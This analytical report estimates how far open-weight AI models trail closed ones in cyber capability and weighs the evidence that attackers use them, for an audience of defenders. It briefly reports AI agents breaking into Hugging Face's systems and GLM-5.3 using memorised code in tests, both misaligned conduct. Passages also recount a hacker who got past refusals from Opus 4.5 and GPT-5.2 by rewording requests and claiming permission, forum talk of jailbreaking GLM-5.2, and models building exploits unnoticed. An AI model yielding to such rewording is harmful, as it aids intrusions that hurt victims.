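In CAISI's evaluation from May 2026, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260. A task that V4 Pro solves half the time has a difficulty of 800. The odds for Opus 4.6 are 10^(199 ÷ 400) ≈ 3.14, which is a 76% chance. For GPT-5.5 they are 10^(460 ÷ 400) ≈ 14.1, or 93%. The same calculation works for harder and easier tasks:

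| Task difficulty | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 10% | 26% | 61% |
| Medium | 50% | 76% | 93% |
| Easy | 90% | 97% | 99% |

The 460-point difference between V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 corresponds to a gap of 51 percentage points on the hard task but only 9 on the easy one, so a test with mostly easy questions can make two models look nearly equal.

Only differences in points are meaningful. Adding 1,000 to every ability and difficulty would not change the predicted chances, so a score of 800 in one CAISI evaluation isn't necessarily equivalent to 800 in another.

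CAISI estimates the scores by finding the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit the record of which models solved which tasks. For V4 Pro's evaluation, it used 35 models and 16 benchmarks in five domains: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It weighted the domains equally so that one with thousands of questions wouldn't outweigh the others. The method can also score a model that has attempted only some of the tasks. For example, V4 Pro's score of 32% on capture-the-flag challenges is an estimate from a subset of them.

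### From ability to months

The score gap is the difference in score between an open-weight model and the best closed model available when it was released. The lag is how much earlier closed models reached the open-weight model's level. CAISI put V4 Pro's lag at about eight months because it performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about that much earlier.

CAISI also draws trend lines through each country's frontier models. In its July report on GLM-5.2, CAISI counted a model as frontier if it was more capable than every earlier model from the same country, and fitted straight lines starting with OpenAI's o1. A trend line makes the result depend less on the release date of a single closed model, but it assumes steady progress.

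That assumption matters if an analyst converts points into months. If GPT-5 scores about 800, like V4 Pro, closed models gained 460 points in the 8.5 months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, or about 54 a month. From Opus 4.6 to GPT-5.5, they gained about 103 a month. A gap of 199 points would equal 3.7 months at the slower rate and 1.9 months at the faster one.

V4 Pro's score has a 95% interval of plus or minus 28 points, or about two weeks at 54 points a month. The uncertainty in the lag is larger than that because the closed models' scores also have errors, and a different set of benchmarks could change the order of the models.

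### One ability or several

CAISI's formula gives each model a single ability score, and a model with a higher score should have a better chance on every task. V4 Pro's results don't fit this well. Its ability score is 199 points below Opus 4.6's, but it did better than Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests and on FrontierScience, a set of difficult science problems.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
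|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| FrontierScience | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repair) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cyber) | 32% | 46% | 71% |

Some of these differences are small enough to be due to chance, but the overall pattern is not. V4 Pro was level with the frontier in mathematics and far behind it in cyber, abstract reasoning and program rewriting. The eight-month figure is a weighted average of these very different results.

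Separate scales for separate skills are useful because an open model can trail closed ones by different amounts on each skill. For GLM-5.2, CAISI fitted one scale for overall capability and another for cyber capability alone. The model was six months behind overall, matching GPT-5.2 from December 2025, and four months behind on cyber, matching Opus 4.6 from February 2026.

*A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* estimates four abilities for each model instead of one, partly because a single scale of difficulty can't represent benchmarks that are trivial for people but hard for AI models. Adding abilities improves the fit to the data, but it doesn't produce a single lag, and analysts still have to decide which ability matters for the threat in question.

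A more basic concern is that the statistical methods may not suit AI benchmark data. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, point out that these data often differ from the human test data the methods were developed for. An exam may have thousands of students who worked independently, while CAISI's data cover 35 models, many of them successive versions from the same few companies. This concern applies more to small differences than to the 460-point gap between V4 Pro and GPT-5.5.

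### AISI's July 2026 study

AISI's July study gave open and closed models the same cyber tasks and looked for closed models with similar results, rather than using this kind of statistical model. On the 70 narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, the most cyber-capable models from four months before it. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

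Both models did worse on "The Last Ones". GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, so its lag was 6.7 months. It reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens on average than any other model, and kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, where it stalled. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a closed model released seven months earlier. Sonnet 4.5 was below the cyber frontier when it came out, so V4-Pro's lag on this range was more than seven months. AISI found broadly similar results on its other ranges.

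AISI's headline lag of four to seven months is for GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model it tested. The seven-month end comes from cyber ranges, which AISI treats as weaker evidence because it has far fewer of them than narrow tasks. But a range is closer to a real attack than a narrow task is, so the longer lag still matters to an analyst worried about autonomous attacks.

In internal tests of open-weight models released from January to September 2025, AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months. The drop to four to seven months is limited evidence that open-weight models are catching up, because the two ranges overlap, AISI hasn't published the earlier results in detail, and the new figure depends on one model. If GLM-5.2 had done slightly worse on the narrow tasks and matched only Opus 4.5, its lag there would also have been 6.7 months, and there would be little sign of narrowing.

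The study also came too early to show whether open-weight models could match the closed models' latest advance. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability AISI had recorded. GLM-5.2 came out two months later and matched the models from before those jumps. AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open-weight models would make similar jumps. By then the best closed models were well ahead on "The Last Ones", with GPT-5.6 Sol in first place, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

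### Why the estimates differ

Epoch estimates that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026, and by 8 points on its index. The index puts about 40 benchmarks on one scale with a method similar in spirit to item response theory, according to *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*. Epoch uses whole benchmarks, whereas CAISI uses individual tasks.

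Mozilla made its own estimate of 4.4 months from METR's data on time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. Mozilla found that the horizon of closed models doubled every 5.5 months. A lag of 4.4 months therefore means that closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long:

2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) ≈ 1.74

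If closed models' horizons doubled every three months instead, the same lag would mean tasks 2.8 times as long.

| Published | Estimate by | Open model and closed match | Tests and method | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT-5 | 16 benchmarks in five domains, single ability | About 8 months |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek's results, as read by CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | Benchmarks that DeepSeek chose | About 2 months |
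| July 2026 | AISI | GLM-5.2, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 70 narrow cyber tasks, average success | 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | GLM-5.2, Opus 4.5 | Cyber ranges, average steps | Nearly 7 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Open models from January to September 2025 | Internal cyber tests | 6 to 10 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2, GPT-5.2 | 15 benchmarks, single ability | About 6 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2, Opus 4.6 | Cyber benchmarks only, single ability | About 4 months |
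| 2026 | Epoch AI | Best open models since January 2026 | General index | 4 months on average |
| September 2026 | Mozilla | Open and closed trends | METR time horizons | About 4.4 months |

Much of the disagreement comes from comparing different models and domains. On cyber alone, CAISI estimated that GLM-5.2 was about four months behind, and AISI estimated the same on its narrow tasks. The two institutes used different tests and statistics, so their agreement is the best reason to trust the figure. CAISI's eight-month estimate is for an older model and covers five domains.

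The largest real conflict between estimates is over V4 Pro, which trails closed models by two months on the benchmarks in DeepSeek's report and by eight months on CAISI's. V4 Pro did worse than the leading closed models on three tests that DeepSeek left out: ARC-AGI-2, PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond. DeepSeek may have chosen benchmarks on which its model did well, or it may have trained the model for the kinds of tasks in popular benchmarks. Either would make the lag look shorter.

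CAISI's two figures for overall capability aren't fully comparable either. The May evaluation gave abstract reasoning a fifth of the weight, and V4 Pro did badly on it. The July report on GLM-5.2 includes no abstract reasoning test, so part of the drop in the gap from eight months to six could come from the change of benchmarks.

The measured lag also depends on timing. AISI and CAISI measure it from a model's release date, when it is shortest. Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, observes that every four to six months a new open-weight model sets off a discussion of how close open models have come. If a new one appears every five months and matches closed models that are four months old, the lag grows to nine months just before the next release and averages 6.5 months over the cycle. Average and release-day figures can therefore differ by months even when both are correct.

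The lag varies by task, too. In Mozilla's summary, Kimi K3 ranked first on a test of building websites and was half a point behind GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of command-line work. On professional knowledge work, it was 92 rating points behind Anthropic's Fable 5. If the ratings use the same 400-point scale, judges would prefer Fable 5's work about 63% of the time. Most of these scores come from the developers.

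### Disputes over CAISI's tests

CAISI's estimate of V4 Pro's lag depends partly on test questions that outsiders can't see. PortBench is private, and ARC-AGI-2's "semi-private" questions have gone to only a few organisations. Outsiders can't check them for errors or judge whether they resemble work that American companies emphasise in training. CAISI also belongs to a government that wants American AI to lead. When it published its 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates", as quoted in Cybernews' *DeepSeek popularity raises concerns*.

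CAISI argues for private tests because models may have seen public questions in training, a problem known as contamination. GLM-5.3's use of memorised code in Irregular's tests supports this concern. Help Net Security adds that cutting off internet access doesn't solve the problem and that Irregular had found the same behaviour in closed models. Contamination could therefore raise the scores of both open and closed models, so public tests could make the lag look shorter or longer than it is.

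But contamination can't explain all of the difference between CAISI's figure and DeepSeek's, because V4 Pro was also far behind on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which CAISI describes as a public benchmark. V4 Pro's score on that benchmark was an estimate, though.

CAISI answers the charge that it chose benchmarks to suit its conclusion by saying that it committed to its overall suite in advance and didn't select tests based on results. It mentions no such commitment by DeepSeek. This is a good answer to one form of cherry-picking, but a suite chosen in advance can still favour one side. CAISI could settle much of the argument by publishing the lag again with each benchmark left out in turn. If the lag stayed near eight months without PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, the private questions would matter much less.

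Cybernews raised a separate objection to the cost comparison, pointing out that CAISI's 2025 finding was based on comparing the very large DeepSeek V3.1 with only one US model, the relatively small GPT-5-mini. CAISI had chosen GPT-5-mini because it performed similarly, and found it cheaper on 11 of 13 benchmarks. This is a fair way to find the cheapest option at a given level of performance, but it doesn't show that US models are cheaper in general.

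For its cost comparison with V4 Pro, CAISI excluded US models that performed significantly worse on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. It scored 749, close enough to V4 Pro's 800 for their 95% intervals to overlap. This time the Chinese model was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher. A method designed to make US models look cheap would probably not have produced that result.

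The wide range partly reflects how the two companies charge. V4 Pro cost $1.74 per million tokens of new input, more than twice GPT-5.4 mini's $0.75, but its price for stored input was only about a fifth of GPT-5.4 mini's. Long tasks that keep rereading the same text therefore favour V4 Pro. The choice of reference model matters even more, since AISI found a much larger cost difference between V4 Pro and Opus 4.5. Mozilla reports that DeepSeek raised its output prices by 2.3 to 4.6 times on 16 August, so the comparison from May is out of date.

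### Tests since July

If open-weight models trail closed ones by about four months, one should have matched Mythos Preview by around August 2026. Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 that month, and in Anthropic's ExploitBench runs it produced six fewer complete exploits than Mythos Preview, with about 410 attempts each. The standard error of the difference in success rates is roughly 2.3 percentage points, larger than the difference itself, so the test can't distinguish the two models. NIST estimated that GLM-5.3 was about four months behind the leading US systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

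Other results suggest a longer lag. Barry's article on Epoch AI's cyber index puts open-weight models six to seven months behind. According to Realtid's *Kinesisk AI hackade nätverk i test*, GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 scenarios in Irregular's simulated attacks, while GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon completed all 12. Irregular used somewhat different scenarios for each model, so the exact gap is uncertain, but it is too large to be explained by a few harder tasks.

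Irregular also gave some evidence of the lag in time. It said GLM-5.3 was following a progression it had seen in closed models beginning with GPT-5.2, from December 2025. GLM-5.3 is about eight months behind if it only matches GPT-5.2, and less if it matches a later model in that progression. Open-weight models are also improving quickly on these tests. In August, only two months before GLM-5.3's result, Kimi K3 became the first open-weight model to complete any of Irregular's scenarios.

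The Vals study that WIRED reported can't add to these estimates, because an analyst can't calculate a lag without knowing which DeepSeek model Vals tested and when it was released.

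## Checking for use by attackers and issuing a warning

To find out whether attackers are using a model, an analyst needs evidence from real attacks and from the people behind them. With open-weight models, very little of that evidence comes from the developer.

### Why private use leaves no provider log

The developer of a closed model can log every request. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?*, an article on sources of threat intelligence, describes these logs as the clearest information about AI in cyberattacks. Anthropic used its logs to uncover a large state-backed attack campaign, and Google compares Gemini's logs with malware from real incidents to see both sides of an attack.

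An attacker who switches to an open-weight model can also choose who will hold the records:

| Where the model runs | Who may have records | What the records may contain |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's API | The developer | Account, payment, prompts and answers |
| Hosting company's API | The hosting company | The same, if the company keeps them |
| Rented server | The cloud company | Account, payment and running time, but usually not prompts |
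| Attacker's own machine | The attacker | Whatever the software saves, until the attacker deletes it |

When an attacker runs a model on a private machine, the prompts aren't sent to another company that could log them. The hub may have a record of the download, but that record doesn't distinguish the attacker from the many other people who downloaded the same files.

Attackers have a reason to keep using closed models as long as those models are clearly better. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* predicts that they will stop using closed models if open-weight models become about as cost-effective, if safeguards block too much of their work, or if most attacks turn out not to need the best models. Attackers can also divide an attack among several providers, so each provider has logs of only one part.

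### What the other evidence can prove

A malware sample can show which model its author meant it to use. Some malware contacts a model during the attack, so its code has to contain the model's name or the address of a server. But a sample alone doesn't show that the malware worked, or that anyone sent it to a victim. A sample also reveals much less about a model that only helped write the malware. Analysts can look for signs that a coding agent wrote the code, but an attacker can remove or fake those signs.

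The prompts, settings and notes on an attacker's computer are better evidence. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) describes how the research group OALABS received a copy of a working directory that a hacker had left on a compromised machine he was using to launch attacks. The files showed that he had broken into at least 14 companies in partly automated attacks, using the closed models Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Over more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one policy violation and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Each time, he reworded the request less aggressively, insisted that he had permission and got what he wanted. Provider logs don't guarantee detection either, because an attack can look like an authorised security test.

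Analysts usually get such files because an attacker was careless or someone broke into the attacker's servers. The OALABS hacker edited his CV on the compromised machine, which gave away his name and where he lived. The security company Check Point monitored the infrastructure that the maker of the VoidLink malware was working on and reconstructed how he had used AI. Careful attackers leave fewer files behind, so the known cases probably make attackers look clumsier than they are.

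Criminal forums show what attackers want and what they are willing to pay for. In June 2026, Axios reported that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easy it was to jailbreak GLM-5.2. Some had gotten the model to explain how to get around its own limits. These posts show interest in GLM-5.2 but don't show that anyone has used it in a successful attack. Jason Baker of GuidePoint Security, who described the posts, also said that many of the AI-generated exploits and malware seen in real attacks weren't very good.

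Forum sellers also have reason to exaggerate. De Gregorio mentions Xanthorox AI, which appeared on criminal forums in early 2025 and was supposedly built for attacks and designed to run on private servers. An advert can't show which model a system like this uses, but an analyst with access to the system could run an output test like the one in *Stemma*.

Internet scans can find model servers that their owners have left open. A scanning program tries large numbers of network addresses, and a badly configured server may reply with a list of its installed models. The reply is good evidence that a model was listed under that name on a reachable machine that day. It doesn't show who owns the machine, what anyone uses the model for, or whether the files match the name. Someone may also be using the server without its owner's permission. Scans miss servers behind a password or firewall, and a careful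 attacker would protect a server this way.

Analysts can also set up honeypots, which are decoy computers that record what intruders do to them. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* recommends building honeypots to attract AI agents and draw information out of them. These honeypots could capture attackers' methods, but an attacker who uses a model only to plan or write code would leave little trace of the model's use in the decoy.

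Incident reports are the best evidence of harm, but they rarely identify a model. Investigators may notice that an intruder worked faster than any person could, which suggests automation but doesn't show which model was used. Many incidents are never investigated, because victims report only 15% of cybercrime to law enforcement, according to the US Department of Justice, as cited in the same article.

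To establish that someone caused harm with Kimi K3, an analyst would need to connect the damage to an attacker and the attacker to the model. An incident report may be enough for the first connection, but the second usually requires malware or working files.

### Documented cases

The LameHug malware is a documented case of attackers using an open-weight model. In July 2025, CERT-UA, Ukraine's government computer emergency team, reported that attackers had emailed it to government officials. LameHug sent written instructions to the model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, through Hugging Face's API and ran the commands it got back. CERT-UA linked the attack with moderate confidence to APT28, a hacking group that Western governments attribute to Russian military intelligence. CERT-UA reported the malware first, although *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* credits Google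 with the discovery.

LameHug used an open-weight model, but the open weights may not have mattered much. The malware relied on a hosted copy, so the attackers gave up the privacy of running the model themselves, and they could have written the same malware to contact a closed model.

A malware sample can come from researchers rather than attackers, as PromptLock did. In August 2025, the security company ESET announced that it had found the first known AI-powered ransomware (malware that locks a victim's files and demands payment). PromptLock used gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, to write its code. ESET had found the samples on VirusTotal, a website where people upload suspicious files, and had not seen any attacks. It soon emerged that researchers at New York University had built PromptLock as a prototype for an academic study.

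| Case | Model | Main evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| LameHug, 2025 | Qwen2.5-Coder (open-weight) | Malware and the emails that carried it | Attempted use |
| PromptLock, 2025 | gpt-oss-20b (open-weight) | Malware samples, then the makers' explanation | Experiment |
| Forum posts, June 2026 | GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | Posts and screenshots | Forum talk |
| OALABS case, 2026 | Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 (closed) | The attacker's working files | Proven harm |

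"Attempted use" is the cautious label for LameHug because the malware and emails don't show what the attackers managed to steal. The case with the best evidence of harm involved closed models. Uren argues that the hacker in that case could now get similar automation from Qwen 3.6 on his own computer. That is plausible for simple attacks, but it is a judgement about what he could do and belongs with the capability evidence.

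Analysts should also avoid confusing open-source attack tools with open-weight models. Criminals have used open-source tools such as HexStrike-AI in attacks, but these tools are scaffolds that need a model, which can be a closed one. Finding HexStrike-AI on a victim's network therefore doesn't establish which model the attacker used.

### Epoch AI's test of GLM-5.3

In October 2026, Epoch AI tested whether an attacker could use GLM-5.3 to exploit the patch gap, a delay in distributing security fixes. Developers of open-source software often publish a fix in the program's code before most users receive the update. Anyone who reads the change may be able to work out the flaw and attack people who still have the old version.

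*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built a working attack on all six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October. In each case, a web page could read a file from a visitor's computer without the visitor clicking on anything. An attacker could have used this to steal saved passwords.

Epoch gave GLM-5.3 the current version of Firefox, a few simple tools and only the information that was public when that version came out. KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026) explains that Mozilla, which makes Firefox, describes security fixes as ordinary improvements to avoid drawing attention to them. After being told to look for fixes that had not yet reached users, the model identified which changes concerned security and chose how to attack without further help. Each attempt could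 last up to 48 hours, and the fastest success took about 12 hours.

Each version cost about $1,000 in computing to attack, but Epoch spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work as a whole, including building a realistic offline test environment and preliminary experiments. The six successful attacks account for only about 6% of that:

6 × $1,000 ÷ $100,000 = 6%

A criminal wouldn't need to do all of Epoch's research, but would probably need to do some of the preparation. The $1,000 is therefore the cost of repeating the attack once the set-up works.

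Six successes out of six is also limited evidence, because the six versions were three main releases and one small update to each, so they shared most of their code. Six independent successes would give a 95% exact interval of 54% to 100% for the chance of compromising another version, and three would give 29% to 100%. The result also applies only to Firefox as it was that autumn. Epoch spent about $100,000 trying to achieve a comparable attack on Google's Chrome browser with GLM-5.3 and did not succeed, but it cautions that this is weak evidence that Chrome is safer.

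The attacks on the latest versions also needed a flaw that nobody had published. According to KIberblick, GLM-5.3 rediscovered it by itself in every attempt, so the test measured more than the ability to read fixes. Epoch reported the flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159 on 27 October, so the same attack should be harder now.

Kumari describes a similar result from Anthropic, whose researchers worked with GLM-5.3 to find several flaws in a browser and combine them into an attack that read files from a visitor's computer. Because people took part, this is weaker evidence of what the model can do alone, but it reduces the chance that Epoch's result came from a peculiarity of its set-up.

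For a threat analyst, it is just as important that the test triggered no safeguards, even though Epoch used GLM-5.3 through commercial providers, including Z.ai. Epoch presented the work as a security exercise but says its actions otherwise looked like those of a real attacker. A hosting company may therefore have a complete record of an attack that nobody noticed.

The test was an experiment, so it doesn't show that criminals have done the same thing. Epoch makes no claim about whether open-weight models help attackers more than defenders overall.

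Antipov (2026), in *Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии*, reports that Mozilla had itself found signs that GLM-5.3 could exploit some fixes. Mozilla now updates Firefox every week and keeps certain tests private until a fix ships, because they can reveal how a flaw works. It also plans to release fixes for different layers of browser protection at different times. An attacker normally needs one flaw to run code within a web page and another to escape the barrier around that page. If Mozilla never leaves both kinds of fix exposed at once, published changes will reveal at most one of the two flaws. Staggering the fixes would not have stopped GLM-5.3's latest attacks, however, because the model found the second flaw without a published fix.

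Faster updates shorten the time in which an attack works. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, an Anthropic study, found a median delay of 19 days between fix and release for the Firefox fixes it examined. With that delay, an attacker who needed two days to build an exploit would have had 17 days to use it before the release. If Mozilla released every fix within seven days, the attacker would have at most five, plus however long users took to restart their browsers.

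### The dispute over "Black October"

In October 2026, researchers disclosed so many critical vulnerabilities that some people called the month "Black October". The best known was php2shell, a pair of flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of websites. Others affected GitLab, which companies use to store and manage code.

A disclosure means that someone found and reported a flaw, often with a fix, but not that anyone was attacked. Antipov reports that Firefox's developers, who have used Anthropic's and OpenAI's models to search for flaws since February, issued more than seven times as many security fixes as in the same period of 2025. Much of the rise in disclosures may therefore come from defenders searching harder. Their fixes could later reduce attacks by removing flaws, or increase them by revealing those flaws to attackers.

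*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) argues that the predicted disaster has not happened. When Anthropic announced Mythos in April, some commentators expected catastrophe if criminals got a similar model. Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, said this "would be an actual disaster". Lambert considers GLM-5.3 the first open-weight model at Mythos's level. In an earlier post, written more than a month after Z.ai released the weights, he found little public evidence that much had changed.

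Lambert offers reasons why a powerful model might not cause immediate disaster. A flaw is only one part of an attack. Someone who used Epoch's Firefox exploit would still have to build a website, bring victims to it and profit from what they stole. Defenders also have the same tools. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July. Lambert accepts that responders were under strain in October but sees their work as a sign that the system was functioning. He still largely stands by his claim that an open-weight Mythos would have been fine, but he has become more nervous about it and says "fine" undersells the turbulence for people who weren't expecting any.

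The opposing argument is that the harm hasn't arrived yet, or that it has but nobody has traced it to a model. In *AI #192*, Zvi Mowshowitz says that security researchers carried out most of the important hacks so far, and that "we are playing on borrowed time". He expects the same techniques to reach people who want to do damage.

*php2shell* (2026), by the security company Hacktron, gives some evidence for this view. The researcher who found php2shell used GPT-5.6 Sol through OpenAI's programme for vetted defenders. After the disclosure, people scanned for vulnerable servers and made many attempts to exploit them. Some of these attempts succeeded against honeypots, but Hacktron found no convincing public evidence of mass exploitation. As of 26 October, neither flaw was on the US government's list of known exploited vulnerabilities.

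Hacktron suspected that open-weight models weren't good enough to adapt the attack to different servers. To test this, it gave five models the same working exploit and asked them to make it work against a different, isolated server. Mythos 5.1 succeeded in about three and a half hours for $100, and GPT-5.6 Sol in just over six hours for $131. GLM-5.3 got the exploit working on a local copy but had not broken into the target after 20 hours. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Kimi K3.1 Pro failed at the first step.

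If Hacktron is right, php2shell caused little damage partly because attackers could use only weaker models freely, and that protection will disappear as open-weight models improve. But three failures on one target are limited evidence. If each open-weight model had a 30% chance of success, all three would still fail about a third of the time:

0.7³ ≈ 34%

Hacktron also offers an explanation unrelated to model capability. Stolen data is hard to sell and criminals risk prison, so many usable flaws may never attract a serious attacker.

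Much of the disagreement depends on whether GLM-5.3 matches Mythos. It nearly did in Anthropic's ExploitBench runs, but Hacktron's test found a large difference, and Barry puts open-weight models six to seven months behind on cyber. In August, before Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, Epoch AI wrote that no open-weight model had comparable cyber capabilities. If GLM-5.3 is still weaker than Mythos in practice, two quiet months after its release can't show that an open-weight Mythos would have been harmless.

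The amount of hidden harm matters too. Suppose, hypothetically, that victims report 15% of serious attacks made with open-weight models, and that investigators publicly identify the model in 20% of those. The chance of tracing any one attack would be:

0.15 × 0.20 = 3%

If there had been ten such attacks, the chance that nobody traced any of them would be 0.97¹⁰, or about 74%. With a hundred attacks, it would drop to about 5%. If the assumed rates are roughly right, a lack of traced cases is therefore weak evidence against occasional use and fairly strong evidence against widespread serious use.

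GLM-5.3 did not cause a general collapse within two months of its release, so Lambert has the better argument on that point. People would have noticed if hospitals or power grids had stopped working, even without tracing the cause to a model. There is much less evidence about smaller crimes or about the next year. LameHug links a real attack to an open-weight model, but it predates GLM-5.3 by a year. Hacktron and Lambert do not trace any of the October attacks to an open-weight model, and researchers with access to the best closed models found most of the flaws that Hacktron lists.

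### A sample warning for Kimi K3

An analyst can warn people about a capability before there is evidence of misuse, as long as the warning clearly distinguishes between capability and misuse. This sample warning, dated 13 August 2026, is based on the joint assessment by AISI and CAISI, which NIST first published on 23 July and updated on 12 August.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | Kimi K3, which Moonshot launched on 16 July. The institutes tested the hosted model, and nobody has confirmed that the published weights perform identically. Add the hashes of the published files. |
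| Finding | Once it has access to a small, weakly defended company network, Kimi K3 can sometimes take it over without human help. It completed a 32-step simulated attack in one of ten attempts. |
| Confidence | High that the tested model can do this. Low on how often it would succeed. Moderate that the published weights can do it too. |
| Access needed | A hosting account, or about 2,800 gigabytes of memory for a private copy at one byte per parameter. The attacker also needs a way into the network. |
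| Evidence of use | This warning relies on tests, which contain no information about real attacks. Private use would leave no provider log. |
| Unknowns | How the model performs against active defenders, whether it can avoid setting off alarms, and how much further training would improve it. |
| Action | Fix flaws in internet-facing systems within hours, check who can log in from outside, and test backups. |
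| Revise after | A confirmed attack, different results from the published weights, a copy that runs on one server, tests with active defenders, or the release of a stronger open-weight model. |

The finding includes "sometimes" and "weakly defended" because readers might otherwise think that Kimi K3 can break into any company. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) worded its December assessment of OpenAI's Astra models with similar care. Help Net Security reports that the NCSC considered it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of UK company networks by themselves.

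The confidence entry has three parts because a single word would hide important differences. One success proves that the tested model can complete the simulation, but the true success rate could be from under 1% to 45%. The published weights may perform differently from the tested model, though it would be surprising if they were much weaker.

The "evidence of use" entry doesn't use the phrase "no evidence of misuse", which many readers would take to mean someone had searched thoroughly and found nothing. If the team did search, it should list where and when it looked. The June forum posts were about GLM-5.2, so they don't belong in this entry.

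The analyst would have had a first reason to revise the warning the next day, 14 August, when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. Axios reported that, of the models Z.ai had tested on ExploitBench, only Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher. The analyst should then add a note about GLM-5.3 and begin a separate warning for it. The Kimi K3 warning would stay in force, because a stronger rival doesn't make Kimi K3 less capable. Hacktron's later failure with Kimi K3.1 Pro wouldn't cancel the warning either, because it involved a different model and a different task.

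### How long defenders have to prepare

The capability lag gives defenders time to prepare, but testing and repairs use up part of it. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that open-weight models match closed ones after 120 days, which is close to the lower end of AISI's range of four to seven months. Testers need 22 days to assess the closed model and issue a warning, and organisations then need 60 days to fix and strengthen their systems:

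120 − 22 − 60 = 38 days

The defenders would finish 38 days before attackers could download a comparable model. Small changes to the assumptions can remove that margin:

| Hypothetical case | Calculation | Days to spare |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 120 − 22 − 60 | 38 |
| Open-weight models take six months to catch up | 183 − 22 − 60 | 101 |
| Organisations need 120 days | 120 − 22 − 120 | −22 |
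| Testers wait for the open-weight release | 0 − 22 − 60 | −82 |

In the last case, the testers do nothing until an open-weight model has the capability, so defenders are exposed for 82 days. This is the best argument for basing warnings on closed models' results. Testers still need to test the open-weight model, because the warning may have been early or wrong.

The lag is also uncertain. If it were equally likely to be any length from 60 to 180 days, the average would still be 120, but there would be an 18% chance that it was shorter than the 82 days defenders need:

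(82 − 60) ÷ (180 − 60) ≈ 18%

A warning that gave only "38 days" would leave out that risk. The calculation also assumes that attackers can't use the closed model in the meantime, yet the OALABS hacker used two closed models. But attackers need time to set up a newly released model, which may give defenders a few more days.

The 60 days are for general work, such as replacing old systems and restricting logins. The assumption may be optimistic, since *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* says companies typically take many weeks or months to fix a vulnerability. Sixty days is also far too long for a flaw whose fix is already public. GLM-5.3 needed less than two days to turn such fixes into attacks on Firefox, so the attacker would be ready more than 58 days before a company on this schedule.

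### What recipients can do without a recall

Because nobody can recall an open-weight model, defenders have to make attacks less likely to succeed. Most of the useful steps are the same whether the attacker is a person or a model, so organisations can take them without proof that criminals have used Kimi K3.

The NCSC's December advice starts with reducing what attackers can reach. Organisations should keep a list of every system connected to the internet and its owner, and put systems behind a company login where they can. If nobody can scan, update or monitor an internet-facing system, its owner should replace it or take it offline. Until then, the owner should assume someone may already have broken into it. The NCSC also recommends passkeys, which are harder to steal than passwords, as well as tested backups and rehearsals of what to do after an attack. It warns that any risk assessment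 from 2025 or earlier is probably out of date.

Software makers can reduce the patch gap. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping security fixes private until they are ready to ship, releasing them faster, and publishing fixes at different times when an attacker could combine the flaws. They worry most about products that take weeks or months to update, which according to KIberblick include routers and phone operating systems. Private code may offer less protection than before, because Anthropic has shown that Mythos can work out flaws from finished Windows programs. Epoch has not tested whether open-weight models can do the same.

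Hosting companies can look for attacks among their customers' requests and close accounts, though Epoch's experience suggests that many don't recognise the attacks. Model hubs can stop offering copies altered for crime. Defenders can use open-weight models too. The Next Web reports that Cisco released open-weight models that search code for vulnerabilities, and that Mistral released a small one that screens text and images against written rules.

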